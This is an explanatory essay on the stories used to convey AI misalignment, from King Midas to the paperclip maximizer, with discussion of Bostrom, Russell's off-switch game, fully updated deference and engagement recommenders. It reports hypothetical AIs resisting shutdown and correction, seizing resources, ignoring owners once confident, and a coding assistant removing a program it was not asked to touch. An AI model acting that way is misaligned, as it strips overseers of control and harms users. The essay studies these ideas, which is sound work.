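# The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and other stories used to explain misaligned AI

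## What the stories are meant to show

Misaligned AI pursues a goal other than the one people wanted it to pursue. Researchers have a technical argument for why such a system could be dangerous, but the public has mostly encountered it through a few stock stories: King Midas and his golden touch, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, humans who use contraception, and corporations that sacrifice everything for profit. For example, in September 2026 the Associated Press published a guide to the ways AI might wipe out humanity, which ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026). Its opening sentence lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war, and paper clip factories covering the whole Earth.

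That same month, IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips...* (2026) retold the paperclip story for a popular-science audience. Stoppel (2026), in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, described an extinction scenario for German readers under the line "Schicksal als Büroklammer" (fate as a paper clip). *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), a book excerpt by the computer scientist Toby Walsh published on December 5, uses the king's name for disasters caused by giving a powerful AI a badly thought-out prompt.

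The list of disease, war and paper clips mixes two kinds of danger. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry either that people will use AI as a weapon or that people will lose control of it. The worry about an engineered plague is mostly about weapons. The paperclip factories and the other three stories are purely about loss of control, because nobody in them means any harm.

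### The four stories

In the Greek legend, King Midas asks a god to make everything he touches turn to gold. The god grants exactly that, and the king's food and drink turn to gold too. Stories about literal-minded genies follow the same pattern, as does the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the paperclip maximizer thought experiment its best-known form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined an AI that is far more capable than any human and whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The AI converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it fights off anyone who tries to change its goal.

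In the evolution story, natural selection favored the ancestors who passed on the most genes, which left humans with a strong appetite for sex. Humans kept the appetite, invented contraception, and now often choose to have few children or none.

In the last story, a corporation exists to earn profit for its owners. Its managers pursue only that goal, and the company pollutes rivers, exhausts its workers and lobbies against laws that would restrict it, though no one inside it intended harm.

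### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What people build, train or tell a system to achieve | A courier's instruction to deliver every parcel by six |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for what people really want | Exam marks, standing in for learning |
| Optimizer | A process or agent that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective | A traveler comparing fares to find the cheapest flight |
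| Outer misalignment | The objective people gave the system was itself wrong or incomplete | A call center pays staff per finished call and gets short calls and unsolved problems |
| Inner misalignment | The system learned a goal different from the objective its trainers used | A dog taught to stay off the sofa learns to stay off it while someone is watching |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not want | A pupil memorizes a leaked answer sheet |
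| Orthogonality thesis | High intelligence can go together with almost any final goal | A gifted chemist can make medicines or poisons |
| Instrumental convergence | Most goals give a reason to seek resources, survive and resist correction | One person wants to open a bakery, another to sail round the world, and both start by saving money |
| Superintelligence | An AI much more capable than humans at nearly every task | None yet; a chess program beats everyone, but only at chess |
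| Inclusive genetic fitness | How well an organism's genes spread, through its own offspring and those of its relatives | An aunt who helps to raise her nieces |

The term "optimizer" is easy to misapply, because almost anything useful looks as if it has a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective it represents. The paper uses a bottle cap as a test case. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Many AI systems are similar. A network that labels photographs is the product of a search (the training process, which adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors), but it generally performs no search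 of its own.

Training can, however, produce a network that itself does search. There are then two optimizers, the training process and the network it produced, and inner misalignment arises when their objectives differ. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that learns to get through mazes. The trainers give it one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same score in training, and the trainers cannot tell from good results which of the two the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects. Outer misalignment, by contrast, is a flaw in the trainers' objective itself, which was fine in the maze example. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading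 guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and directly manipulates their facial muscles.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, could in principle serve more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, is weaker than people tend to think, because it is only about what is possible. It leaves open which goals real systems will end up with, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may well be hard in practice. The thesis counters the comforting reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom's answer holds even if there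 are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, because a system could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

### The argument in four premises

Behind the stories stands an argument, and it has four steps.

1. Capable goal-seeking: people will build systems that pursue goals capably.
2. A wrong goal: those goals will differ from what people want, because people stated them wrongly or the systems learned them wrongly.
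3. Convergent power-seeking: most goals, pursued far enough, reward gaining resources and resisting correction.
4. Failed correction: people will not be able to correct the system in time.

Other writers divide the argument into steps differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a very similar four-step version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, under the name "competent non-aligned agents". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six premises. The additional ones include the claims that there will be strong incentives to build such systems and that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, add an earlier step, arguing that AI progress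 will not stop at the human level.

The bottle cap example matters because the first premise holds only if AI systems make their own plans and carry them out, as Bostrom in 2003 expected a general superintelligence to do. A world full of very powerful AI tools that don't search for anything would not have this problem, though it would have plenty of others.

A wrong goal is not alarming by itself, as a badly set thermostat shows. The convergence premise is what makes a wrong goal dangerous. *The Superintelligent Will* argues that a system with a goal for the future has a reason to stay switched on, because it can act on that goal later only if it is still running. This applies whether the goal concerns paperclips, sand grains or cancer cures. If its owners propose to give it a different goal, the system will judge the proposal by its present one. The change will usually look bad, since it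 would leave one fewer agent working toward the present goal. Neither step assumes a survival instinct or resentment of the owners. Bostrom dislikes even the word "drive" here, because a reason to act need not involve an urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals.

In September 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave the same reasoning. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", with no bad actor involved. This is blunter than the thesis it rests on, Bostrom's claim that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Other reasons can outweigh an agent's reason to grab resources.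 The qualification "pursued far enough" also matters a great deal, because a program told to make a hundred paperclips has far less obvious use for a planet than one told to make as many as possible.

The premise that people will fail to correct the AI may be the easiest to forget. Engineers get most things wrong at first and then fix them, and if they could do the same with AI, the first three premises would describe a harmful but fixable problem. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to block any interference, possibly by persuading its handlers to release it from an isolated computer. *Superintelligence 12* concludes that "We don't get a second try". AI Impacts lists the objection that power comes in many forms and it is unclear that greater competence beats all the others in the end. The same list notes that the argument seems to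 apply to corporations too, so anyone who makes it needs to explain why corporations have not destroyed humanity.

The argument requires all four premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 41 percent for all four together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one of those chances is 10 percent instead, the total drops to about 5 percent. A story that makes one premise feel certain can therefore barely raise the probability of the conclusion if another premise is unlikely.

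### How a story can fail

The most common weakness is that a story supplies one premise and lets the audience assume the rest. The maze agent, for example, shows how a system can learn the wrong goal, but it has nothing to do with seizing power or escaping correction. An agent that runs to red objects is just a faulty product. The example is still a good one, as long as nobody presents it as the whole case.

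A story can also add a premise that the argument does not contain. Tales of machines that come alive and rise against their makers suggest that the danger depends on hatred or consciousness. Bostrom rejects both ideas in an interview in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he describes the worry as a system "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want". People who think the argument depends on hatred can easily dismiss it by pointing out that software does not hate anyone. More subtly, a story can mislead people about a premise that the argument does contain, in this case the second. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for safety researchers, many people took the paperclip story to be about a badly chosen instruction, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has since stated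 that the intended lesson was about a wrongly learned goal.

The teller of a story about AI may offer it as an illustration, as evidence by analogy, or as a forecast, and each is open to different objections.

An illustration only has to make an argument clear, so it can be as unlikely as its author likes. According to the wiki entry, paperclips suited the purpose because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they stir no feelings. Bostrom told Ford that the paperclips were a "stand-in" and a "cartoon example", and that almost any other goal would do in their place. The story would fail if it misrepresented the argument, but it doesn't fail just because no company would ask a superintelligence for paperclips.

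When an analogy is offered as evidence, the teller points to something that really happened and infers that AI will go the same way. The inference is only as good as the likeness between the two cases. People use evolution and corporations this way because both are real. Hubinger and colleagues are unusually careful about it. They present human evolution as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say in the same footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. An existence proof is a single case that shows a thing can happen. If humans count as one, then an optimizing process can produce minds whose goals differ from its own objective. But a single case doesn't show how often that happens, or whether AI training is similar enough to natural selection to have the same result.

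A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it should be judged by how probable it is and, later, by whether it came true. *The Problem* forecasts that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and this forecast does not mention paperclips.

A story can be taken for something other than its intended use. When an Associated Press explainer lists paper clip factories alongside nuclear war, readers will naturally take both as scenarios with some chance of occurring, and will judge the paper clips absurd. The explainer also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, who calls the industry's doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and suspects that they help AI companies to recruit. That may be so, but his quoted remarks do not identify any of the four premises as false. The writer Erik J. Larson makes a more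 interesting complaint in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), that we learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about human intuitions and fears. This seems right if they are offered as evidence, since nobody finds out how real machines behave by imagining one, but it has less force if they are offered as illustrations. Larson's own examples include the young Einstein running alongside a beam of light, which nobody reads as a prediction.

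The later sections examine which of the four premises each story supplies, whether it also implies a false one, and whether its audience understood what kind of claim the teller was making.

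## King Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, 1960 to 2026

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, brought the old tales into the discussion of AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the belief, held by many people at the time, that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His evidence was a checkers program that used the record of earlier games to adjust how it judged a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

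Wiener worried most about speed. People can stop a machine in time only if they understand what it is doing, and a fast machine may finish before they understand it. He pointed out that the sorcerer's apprentice might drown before he found the spell to stop the broom, even if the spell were in his master's library. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has the same kind of unlimited objective as Bostrom's paperclip maker of 2003, but it does not prevent its owner from switching it off.

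Wiener's most famous sentence follows from this. He warned that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it is running, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, they should make very certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition matters as much as the advice. In terms of the four premises, Wiener combined a wrong goal with failed correction, and the correction fails because people are slow, not because the machine resists them.

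Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had built IBM's checkers program, published a reply in the same journal that year. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from the odd malfunction, it puts out only what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer chose. This is a good answer to stories about machines that develop desires of their own, but a weak one to Wiener, because a machine with no will would still pursue "maximum productivity" if its owner gave it that goal.

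### Literal-minded magic

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener told the tales at greater length and drew from them all the moral that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". His best example was W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

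Some of the tales fit this moral badly. The jinni whom a fisherman frees from a jar in the *Arabian Nights* grants no wish, literally or otherwise. He has sworn to kill whoever releases him, and the fisherman survives by flattering him back into the jar. The jinni is dangerous because he is malicious, and the argument about AI does not need malice. The monkey's paw is a doubtful case too. A holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, and it brings a family £200 in about the cruelest way possible. An optimizer would take whichever route scored best, cruel or not. The apprentice's broom fits much better, since it does a sensible job promptly and lacks only a stopping point.

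Wiener had earlier used a djinnee in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to represent a machine that learns. He wrote that such a machine is not obliged to make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. This is closer to inner misalignment than to a badly worded wish, although later writers mostly wrote about the wish.

In the 1964 book, Wiener also gave two reasons why badly stated purposes had done so little damage until then. First, people usually get what they want through feedback. They compare the results so far with what they hoped for, and turn back if the two diverge. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle to let him take over. Second, people had long lacked the power to carry out their bad ideas thoroughly. He argued that as engineering removed that limit, a partial view of what people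 want would stop being harmless.

Twenty years later the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took up the same tales in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984). It appears in the Bluejay Books edition of *True Names*, Vinge's story about programmers who live half their lives inside a computer network. The afterword is dated October 1, 1984, but the text online differs slightly from the printed version. One web copy has a note that it was "considerably revised", and another is labeled a "Society of Mind" version, after Minsky's book of that name.

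In the revised text, Minsky describes three risks. The first is that servants will misread people's goals. This risk grows with the servants' freedom to choose the means, and people may not notice the mistake until it is too late. Minsky cites Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. The second risk is self-deception. People like to think that they have clear wishes and merely struggle to express them, but Minsky says that minds are not built that way. If a genie offered three wishes, the sensible first one would be "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" The third risk comes from programs that improve themselves. They could become so powerful that a small, careless design error would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of people's.

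Minsky's second risk is more fundamental than the one Wiener warned about. Wiener wrote as though people have a purpose they "really desire" and the difficulty lies in getting it into the machine. If Minsky is right, the purpose itself is muddled and would remain so even if people could convey it perfectly.

### Russell's claim about the forgotten variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, stated the moral in nearly mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the tales of Midas, the genie and the apprentice, in which "you get exactly what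 you ask for, not what you want". Surveys of AI researchers have since used the passage to ask how serious the problem is.

Suppose, for example, that Midas has ten hours a day to divide between getting gold (*x*) and getting food (*y*), so that *x* + *y* = 10. He values the combination at ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of either good adds the same amount of value, and the value falls without limit as either good runs out. But he tells his machine only about the gold, so the machine's proxy for his values is *x* alone.

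| Gold (*x*) | Food (*y*) | Score on the proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

The best division is five hours each for gold and food. The machine keeps cutting the time for food only because that time could go to gold. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1 percent but destroys more value than the whole move from 5 hours of gold to 9.9.

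Suppose Midas starts with one hour on each good and eight hours idle, which has a value of 0. A weak machine that fills the idle hours with gold brings him to (9, 1) and a value of 2.20. He would be delighted and see no sign that the objective was wrong. The trouble starts only when the machine runs out of idle hours and begins taking hours from food. An incomplete objective can therefore pass every test while a system is weak and fail once the system becomes stronger.

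Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyzed the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can gain more of one attribute only by giving up another. Because it keeps improving its score indefinitely, it drives the omitted attributes toward their lowest possible levels. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the person's overall value to fall arbitrarily low. Roughly, this happens when no attainable amount of the included attributes can make up for continued losses of the others.

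The result depends heavily on that condition. If Midas valued gold and food as perfect substitutes, so that his true value was *x* + *y*, spending all ten hours on gold would suit him as well as any other division. If his value was √*x* + √*y*, the machine's plan would give him 3.16 instead of 4.47, a loss of 29 percent, which is bad but not catastrophic. With the logarithm, the result is catastrophic because having no food counts as infinitely bad. That is about right for food and air, but not for everything an objective might leave out.

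In Russell's own examples, omitting a variable tends to be fatal. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, people ask an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and the chemical reaction it finds uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), an article based on an interview with Russell, describes a household robot that must make a tasty, high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, so it cooks the cat.

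In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) claims more than the mathematics supports. He calls the practice of giving machines fixed, known objectives the "standard model" of AI, and says that a highly competent machine and humans who cannot fully specify their preferences are enough to assure catastrophe. But catastrophe is assured only if the variables left out of the objective also compete with those in it, at least one of the omitted variables is vital, the machine keeps going, and nobody can stop it. *Of myths and moonshine* was more accurate because it qualified its claims with "often" and "may".

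Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* important "as an artifact", apart from its arguments, because it proved that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled that role earlier, but Bostrom is a philosopher.

### A machine that asks first

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he sets out three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices. He and his colleagues turned this into a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players get the same payoff, the human's, but only the human knows what it depends on.

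In this game the robot treats a request as evidence, rather than as an order to carry out to the letter. Conn quotes Russell as saying that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want", and that such a robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to include his food, drink and relatives. It would then have suggested that he point at things and say a magic word.

The more surprising result is about the off switch. Imagine a robot that plans to dig up its owner's lawn and plant vegetables. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner would gain 10 units of value from this and a 40 percent chance that the owner would lose 10. The robot has three options:

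- If it digs at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it announces the plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner allows the digging when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot prefers to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule telling it to, because it is uncertain of its objective and so has a reason to defer to humans. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting for them. Uncertainty about the objective would therefore address both the problem of a wrong goal and people's failure to correct it.

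The main objection is that the robot becomes less uncertain over time. Suppose that after years of watching the owner, the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, and that the owner makes the wrong call one time in ten. Digging at once is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5. The robot should now ignore the owner, even though it is still uncertain and, under Russell's second principle, may never become completely certain.

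Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, the owner does better on average when the robot stops deferring. But a robot that is confident and wrong about what people value will ignore the owner when the owner's veto is most needed. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's mistake in setting up the robot's beliefs about human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Giving a robot wrong beliefs about what people want can therefore recreate the problem of giving it the wrong objective.

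Learning values from behavior is hard because people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing behavior alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their errors, because the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. A smoker may want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep failing. Minsky's complaint about people who imagine they have pure wishes also applies to Russell's robot.

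Even so, a robot that asks before carrying out a wish is better than one that simply grants it, and would prevent many ordinary accidents. The off-switch result holds under its assumptions. It shows that the machine has reason to listen to people for a time, but it does not guarantee that this will last.

### The recommender as a modern Midas

Russell's usual real-world example is the systems that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Companies design them to maximize clicks or viewing time. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that engagement is a poor stand-in for what users want and, separately, that the systems have learned to change the users. He reasons that people with extreme views click more predictably, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks will push people toward extremes, although nobody at the company intended it.

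There is good evidence for the first claim. In 2012, YouTube replaced one proxy with another, switching from counting views to counting viewing time because views rewarded misleading titles and pictures. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested engagement as a proxy more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with the posts that the same users would have seen in chronological order. In an ordinary case of outer misalignment, the algorithm favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, and those posts left them feeling worse about their opponents.

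The second claim has not held up well, at least for YouTube. It had some early support from *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), in which Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined more than 300,000 videos and found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. This shows that people moved to more extreme channels, but not whether YouTube's recommendations caused the move.

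For *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no sign that recommendations systematically led viewers to far-right videos. People who watched such videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, and often reached the videos from those sites. Annie Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 study of about 1,200 Americans. A small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to non-subscribers.

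In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed only the recommendations. For heavy consumers of partisan videos, following the recommendations led to more moderate viewing than the users had chosen.

YouTube may have repaired its algorithm before the period covered by the 2023 and 2024 studies. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and both studies used later data. This is a reasonable objection to relying on them, but most of the 2021 study's data comes from before the change. If the repair did work, it also poses a problem for the wider argument, because people noticed a bad objective and corrected it while the system was running. Recommenders are therefore a good example of a wrong objective,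 but Russell should not rely on his claim that they radicalize users. The studies do not test whether some other system, given more freedom to influence people over months, would learn to make them more predictable.

### What the tales leave out

The Midas story illustrates one half of the second premise, that people can state a goal wrongly. It does this very well, because listeners see at once that the wish was sincere, the god cheated nobody, and the result was a disaster. It does not illustrate the other half, that a system can learn a goal nobody stated.

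The stories of Midas and the broom also lack the first premise. Midas's touch converts whatever his hand meets but doesn't plan how to reach more, and the broom carries water without searching for better ways to carry it. Neither is an optimizer by the bottle-cap test, so a listener has to imagine the intelligence.

The largest gap is the third premise, convergent power-seeking. Nothing in the story of Midas makes the golden touch protect itself. Goethe's poem about the apprentice comes closest, because when the boy splits the broom with an axe, both halves get up and fetch water. But the broom does not multiply in order to keep the water coming. Russell knows that the Midas story does not cover this premise, and he adds a separate argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a machine has reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal is. He illustrates it with a coffee-fetching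 robot: "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

The tales are misleading on the fourth premise, because almost all of them end with a correction. In Ovid's version, the god Bacchus takes pity on Midas and tells him to wash in the river Pactolus, which removes the golden touch. Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold in his retelling of the 1850s, and she recovers too. The sorcerer comes home and stops the broom. The fisherman gets his jinni back into the jar, and the family with the monkey's paw uses the last wish to send the ghost away, although their son stays dead. Wiener noticed the pattern in 1964 and complained that a *deus ex machina* rescues the apprentice.

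Russell jokes that when a genie grants three wishes, "our third wish is always to undo the first two wishes". The joke illustrates bad specifications well, but its genie still takes orders, and people can correct a machine that would accept a third wish. Dafoe and Russell (2016) state the concern better in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they attribute the risk to the unpredictability and "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives. They credit Wiener with stating this problem clearly in 1960.

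The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice with Pandora, Frankenstein and the Y2K bug among the fears that have always found a technophobic audience. He complains that stories of AI disaster project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That criticism fits tales of robot uprisings but not the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, because the broom and the golden touch cause harm without any desire to dominate.

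### From the wish to the prompt

By 2026 millions of people were typing instructions to AI systems every day, and the tale took on a more practical meaning. In December 2026, Live Science introduced an excerpt on the "King Midas problem" from Walsh's book *God AI*. Its introduction blames the disaster on a badly thought-out prompt, so readers who meet Midas there will learn that the problem lies in how people phrase their requests. The book has larger concerns. According to The Point's review, Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, and takes the risk of extinction seriously.

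In *The Genie Did Exactly What It Was Told*, Avis (2026) describes how, while she was moving to a new PC, the coding assistant Claude Code uninstalled a program she had never meant it to touch. She blames herself for not being clear enough and recommends the old genie stories as the best guide to working with AI.

Telling users to word their prompts carefully is sensible advice, but it misrepresents misalignment in two ways. First, a prompt is an instruction to a system that already exists, whereas the objective in Wiener's and Russell's argument is what its makers built or trained the system to achieve. Rewording the prompt doesn't change that objective or anything else the system learned in training. Second, the advice makes the problem look like a lack of skill that a more careful writer could overcome. Wiener thought that a designer would have to foresee every step, and Russell's remedy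 is based on the view that nobody can list everything people want. Whether a highly capable machine would understand the intended meaning anyway is a separate dispute.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan keep more of the original point in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026). They say that Midas could not list every restriction on his wish in advance, and that nobody who gives tasks to an AI agent can do so either. An agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims might simply deny them all. People have always given one another incomplete instructions, they argue, and have relied on human judgment to fill in what is reasonable. They therefore propose measuring the agent instead of training the user, with a "genie coefficient" that would record how far an agent's actions drift from what the user meant. Benchmarks that count only completed tasks do not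 show this.

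## The paperclip maximizer as first argued, 2003 to 2014

The paperclip maximizer first appeared in public in 2003, in a mailing-list message and then in a conference paper. Unlike Midas's golden touch, it makes plans, gathers resources and defends itself.

### Who thought of it first

The oldest known mention is in a message Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on March 11, 2003, to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He argued that a hostile AI need not have any quality that people would admire. It could be "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and he added that this looks stupid to people only because they bring their whole human morality to the question. He did not present the paperclips as a new idea or explain how the AI had acquired its goal.

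Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from July 28 to August 2 of the same year. Paperclips first appear in the paper as one of two examples of motives that are not humanlike. The other example is a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. Paperclips appear again in the scenario of the paperclip factories, which results from "a big mistake" by well-meaning programmers. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

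The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris later asked Yudkowsky whether the thought experiment was Bostrom's. According to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me", but conceded that it could still be Bostrom. He remembers an earlier, more detailed message than the March 2003 one. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but it has not surfaced publicly. It may still exist, because searches of the old archives have been imperfect. One search of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded, dated its first discussion of paperclips to June 2004, but missed a February 2004 message in which he referred to "making lots of paperclips" as though readers would know what he meant.

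Yudkowsky's March message came four and a half months before the conference, but people write conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may already have had the example. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's texts in the paper, though he credited nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention and Bostrom's paper has the earliest known full scenario, but the dates don't show whether either man got the idea from the other. Most of the credit went to Bostrom. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen 2014) and the 2025 book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* both named him as the creator.

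### The factory and the squiggle

In the best-known version, which Bostrom told in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI's owners have it run a factory and give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. This is outer misalignment, because the AI has exactly the goal that its owners gave it.

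In Yudkowsky's version, the AI comes from a research laboratory whose staff want something sensible but fail to get that goal into the machine, which is an example of inner misalignment. The AI ends up with what he called "a randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes). The highest-scoring outcome happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip, which nobody asked for and which could not hold paper. Yudkowsky complained to Harris that the factory version resembles a Hollywood plot, which requires somebody to be stupid, and said that the people at Google are not dumb enough to tell an AI to make paperclips.

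The two versions need different remedies. The factory's owners could at least try a better instruction, such as "make enough clips to fill this month's orders". Better wording would not help the laboratory, because its AI never adopted the instruction. People usually use a comparison with evolution to argue why training might produce such an alien goal.

Neither text from 2003 quite matches either version. Yudkowsky's message doesn't mention molecular shapes or failed training, so the evidence for what he originally meant is his later account. Bostrom's "big mistake in designing its goal system" sounds like outer misalignment, but he did not write that the programmers wanted paperclips. He was also recommending machines whose designers would state the top goal explicitly. The distinction that Hubinger and colleagues drew in 2019 between the trainers' objective and the learned one barely arises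 in such machines, but it matters a great deal for today's language models, because developers train them and cannot simply write a final goal into them.

The disagreement eventually reached the wiki shared by the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The older entry, the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, credited Bostrom with the first description. The revision history on the Alignment Forum shows that an editor, Raymond Arnold, changed the name to "squiggle maximizer" and the credit to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then changed the credit again to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Arnold had made these edits by April 2023. The renamed entry is a little confused, since it opens with molecular squiggles but still uses Bostrom's line about turning the Earth into paperclip factories.

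Some members objected that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer were now two different ideas, despite their common origin, and that the edit had removed the better-known one. One defended the factory story as a good introduction for beginners, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. The objectors seem right about the name, because by 2023 people had been using "paperclip maximizer" in the factory sense for years, and a wiki can have two entries. Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger as a point about AI, because people who know only the factory story will naturally conclude that the solution is to give better orders.

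### From a dull goal to a catastrophe

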